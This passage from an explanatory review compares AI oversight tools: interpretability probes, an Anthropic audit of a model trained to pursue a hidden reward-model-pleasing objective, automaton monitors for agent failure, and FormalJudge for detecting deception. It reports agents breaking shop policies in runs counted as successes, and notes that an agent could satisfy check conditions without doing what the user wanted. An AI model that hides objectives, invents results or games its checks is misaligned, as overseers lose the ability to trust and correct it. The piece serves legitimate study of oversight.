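The features did help the researchers find a mistake in their data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by identifying questions. The researchers corrected this before the main comparison, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too.

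Even this advantage may not be specific to sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders could reveal spurious patterns and poor data, but that simple baselines gave similar results. In a blog post, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe promising results that repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four sparse autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

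Google DeepMind's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in its 2025 update because of its own results and similar ones from other researchers. Later that year, the team argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should choose a problem that matters, measure progress on a concrete task and try simple methods first. By that standard, a linear probe is the better tool for detecting harmful requests. Even with its near-perfect score, the probe may not be usable as an alarm, because false alarms can outnumber true ones when misuse is rare, as with GAVEL.

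### Dangers that nobody can label

A linear probe needs labelled examples, and some dangers are hard to label. Suppose an overseer wants to distinguish a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what its user believes. If both models are capable, they give the same answers to questions the user can answer correctly, so a probe trained on those questions might not learn to tell the models apart. The overseer can't use questions nobody can answer either, because nobody can label which answers are honest.

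Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this. He disputes that DeepMind's experiment tested whether sparse autoencoders find good features, because even perfect features might not make a detector generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would be to let people use the features' names to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

Marks and his colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features that seemed to represent gender, without using any examples labelled by gender. This worked well, but somebody later found that deleting gendered words from the text did too. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, though he still thinks the approach could work where no simple alternative exists. Another participant in the discussion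 doubted that such cases would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

Anthropic tested a harder version of the problem in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to behave in whatever way it predicted reward models (networks that rate answers during training) would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

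This result shows that access matters, but it does not show how much the sparse autoencoders helped, because the three successful teams also had the training data. Marks, who worked on the study, later said that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. Finding a model's objective may be harder in practice, because an outside auditor often lacks the training data and the objective may not be one that the developer planted.

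Features can also be useful even when they detect malice no better than a probe does. During a safety test, "fake" appeared among the words a model was ready to output, which gave the overseer a reason to doubt a good result.

### What readability costs

For agents, the most direct comparison comes from two overlapping research groups. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests four monitors on the same records of agents' actions: a recurrent neural network; a transformer; a soft finite-state machine, which assigns a probability to each of its states instead of choosing one; and an ordinary automaton extracted after training. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) develops the approach and measures what the automaton loses.

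A program first divides each step of a run into fields, such as the action, the tool and the result. A small network then assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 types of event. The network learns whichever types help it predict failure, rather than using types chosen in advance. The main neural monitor, a recurrent network, takes the probability of every type, while the automaton takes only the most likely type. To keep the automaton small, a program merges states with similar failure rates. Each remaining state has an estimate, based on other runs, of the risk that the agent is about to fail.

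The monitors had to recognise when a run was within three steps of failing, and were scored on the average precision of their warnings. Suppose two of four moments come just before a failure, and a monitor ranks them first and third by risk. Precision is the share of moments flagged so far that are correct. It is 1 when the first is found and 2/3 when the second is found, so the average precision is 0.83. A monitor that ranked moments at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of moments that come just before a failure.

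| | WebArena (web browsing) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | SkillsBench (coding) | TerminalBench (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Language-model judge | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Neural monitor | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Extracted automaton | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Average states in the automaton | 24 | 14 | 10 | 18 |

The automata kept about 91 per cent of the neural monitor's score on average across the warning periods Huang and colleagues tried. For three-step warnings, the figure ranged from 93 per cent in web browsing to 72 per cent on the command line.

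On the coding tasks, the researchers traced the drop in score to two changes. Giving the neural monitor only the most likely event at each step lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.56, and replacing the monitor with the automaton lowered the score to 0.51. They also trained soft finite-state machines and saw a similar drop, of 0.04 to 0.11, when they forced these machines to use definite states and transitions.

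The automata did much better than the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the comparison put the judge at a disadvantage. It had no examples to learn from and had to estimate whether a run would fail within exactly three steps, while an overseer would more naturally ask whether anything had gone wrong. The researchers also scored it on only 200 moments per benchmark.

The neural monitor beat a simpler baseline in only 9 of 24 settings, mostly those with short warning periods. The baseline averaged the words in the record so far and ignored their order. With longer warning periods, knowing the order of events often didn't help.

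*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds the machine more simply, by recording which action directly follows which, with no settings to adjust. The paper reports that this takes milliseconds and that the resulting machine can predict failures and stop runs early. The researchers also used the machines to give agents a memory of earlier workflows, and this beat an existing method on all eight datasets.

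### Automata that never raised an alarm

A good ranking doesn't guarantee that a monitor can raise useful alarms. Huang and colleagues let each monitor raise a false alarm on about 10 per cent of successful runs. Under this limit, none of the automata for web browsing raised an alarm.

The researchers set the alarm threshold using 136 successful runs, at most 12 of which could cross it. But in every automaton, at least 15 of these runs passed through the riskiest state, so an alarm for that state would have broken the limit. Any threshold low enough to trigger an alarm for a safer state would also have triggered one for the riskiest state, so the threshold had to be higher than every state's risk.

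The neural monitor didn't have this problem, because almost every run had a different highest risk and the threshold could fall between two of them. In web browsing, it caught 51 per cent of the failing runs and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the successful ones.

In customer service, the automaton caught 99.6 per cent of failing runs, almost the same as the neural monitor's 99.7 per cent. It raised fewer false alarms (8.7 per cent against 12.3 per cent), but its warnings came somewhat later. Depending on the task, then, using a readable automaton instead of the neural monitor sacrificed anywhere from almost none to all of the ability to raise an alarm.

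More states can restore the alarms but make the automaton harder to read. On the coding tasks, stricter merging reduced the number of silent automata from 13 to 1 but raised the number of states from 9–14 to 80–167. Another option is to use the neural monitor for alarms and the automaton to help people interpret them.

### From a warning to an explanation

A reviewer can learn more from an automaton's states than from a risk score. In the automaton that Hu and colleagues extracted for web browsing, repeated clicking led to a state with a risk of 0.52, while repeatedly returning to earlier pages led to one with a risk of 0.09. A reviewer could see from this that an agent returning to earlier pages several times is probably correcting itself.

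Hu and colleagues also want to use the states to decide who is responsible when an agent causes harm. One risky state is associated with badly chosen search queries, and they attribute it to the developer of the agent's search skill, who failed to specify what the skill should retrieve. They define a party's causal contribution as

P(harm in this run) − P(harm if that party's decisions had been removed)

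The trial shows how often agents in a given state soon fail, but it doesn't measure this difference. Difficult tasks might cause both strange searches and failures, in which case a better search skill might not prevent the failure. An investigator can start from the state, but to assign responsibility they would need to run the task again with a different skill, or find other evidence about what would have happened.

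The clearest gain in auditing came from rules that people wrote. Huang and colleagues examined 359 customer-service runs in a simulated shop and wrote five rules based on the shop's policies. One rule let an agent cancel an order only while it was pending, and another required refunds to go to the original payment method or the customer's gift card. They combined the rules with the automaton, used model checking to find possible violations, and confirmed each one in the original record.

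Of the 265 runs that the benchmark marked as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. In five of these, the shop's software accepted every action. A monitor trained only to predict failure is not trained to flag such runs, because the benchmark counts them as successes. An overseer who cares how an agent reaches its goal would want to know about them.

The rules also helped explain individual failures. In one task, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of boots and return another item, and preferred the exchange if only one was possible. The failing agent tried the return first, which changed the order's status and blocked the exchange. The successful agent made the exchange first. Both agents broke the rule about order status and differed in which action they took first, so the violation alone didn't distinguish success from failure.

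The learned automaton may not have been necessary. A program could have checked all 359 records directly against the five rules, and the researchers had to go back to those records anyway, because the automaton can join parts of different runs into a sequence that never happened. The researchers haven't yet tested whether correcting the violations would make agents more successful.

### Leaving the logic to a solver

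A symbolic description can also cover a single run instead of the whole agent. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model breaks a user's request into small factual questions and answers them from the record of what the agent did. It then writes the request as logical conditions, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas exactly, determines whether the answers satisfy them.

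Their example is a trip to Paris with a budget of $800. If the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 that starts on 15 March. The solver checks two conditions:

- The total cost is at most the budget. Since 750 ≤ 800, this is true.
- If there is a flight, the hotel doesn't start before the day of arrival. Since 15 March is before 16 March, this is false.

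The verdict is therefore "unsafe", which is correct. But the second condition is weaker than the request. A hotel booking starting on 20 March would satisfy it, although the user asked for one starting on the day of arrival. The solver would correctly prove that the booking met the condition, and the overseer would approve a trip with no hotel for the first four nights.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most remaining errors come from the language model, when it translates the request or extracts facts from the record. The solver removes mistakes in combining the facts, but it can't detect a wrong fact or a missing condition.

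The method was compared with a language model that judged the whole record at once, and with one that wrote and ran a Python program to check it. All three used Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives averages over runs by seven agents.

| Test | Language model alone | With Python | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| Following a user's constraints | 66.2% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
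| Deception, such as invented results | 65.4% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

FormalJudge did best with every agent on every test. It detected deception with over 90 per cent accuracy even when the judge model had 7 billion parameters and the agent had 72 billion, so the method may help overseers whose models are weaker than the ones they oversee.

These percentages measure agreement with a panel of three language models, not with people. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge. The panel read each record three times and took a majority vote, which should remove some random errors but not mistakes that all three models tend to make.

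Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to mathematical proof. That seems doubtful in a case like the Paris trip. Once the cost has been extracted as 750 and the budget as 800, Python can compare the two numbers as reliably as a solver can. The improvement may come mostly from asking small, specific questions about the record. A fair test would give Python and the solver the same extracted facts.

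The failed conditions also helped agents correct their work. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw them and tried again, the share of its responses judged safe rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent over three rounds. The best prompting-based alternative reached 85.5 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 30.8 to 49.4 per cent, so precise feedback doesn't help much if an agent can't act on it. An agent that sees the conditions can also satisfy them without doing what the user wanted, for instance by moving the hotel booking to 20 March.

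### Whether people can use the descriptions

A person checking a symbolic description still has to notice small differences in meaning, such as the one between "not before the day of arrival" and "on the day of arrival". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people to judge whether formal specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid would keep it safe and let it complete its task. They were right only 45 per cent of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, which made them especially poor at recognising bad ones, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

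The specifications were written in temporal logic, which describes what must happen and when, and is harder to read than GAVEL's phishing rule. Translating them into ordinary language or showing examples of permitted behaviour might help. But the result is a reason for caution about any approach that relies on people to check the specification after a computer has checked everything else.

Simple models can cause problems as well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its prediction from features such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only the prediction. Those who saw a simple calculation were better at anticipating the model's predictions. But participants who saw how the model worked were worse at noticing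 and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

A description can therefore make people better at predicting a model but worse at catching its errors. The study's participants weren't professional overseers, though, and a different display might have drawn their attention to the unusual apartments. An alarm that points to one risky state may also be easier to use than a full calculation.

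*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that give people different amounts of time. Some overseers watch a system in real time and correct individual outputs, some look for patterns across many outputs and change the system, and some check whether it complies with laws and contracts. A reviewer with a week to study the shop's 21 rule violations can compare each one with the original record, but a person who must stop an agent within seconds can't read an automaton in that time.

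Gaube and colleagues also point out that people need the power to intervene as well as the ability to recognise a problem. Otherwise, an organisation can hold them responsible for failures they could not prevent. ProbGuard's warnings and FormalJudge's failed conditions can prompt an agent to correct itself, but neither result shows whether they would help a human overseer catch more. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same agent records and the same amount of time, but giving only one group the symbolic descriptions. They could then compare the failures each group found and the harmless runs it wrongly stopped.
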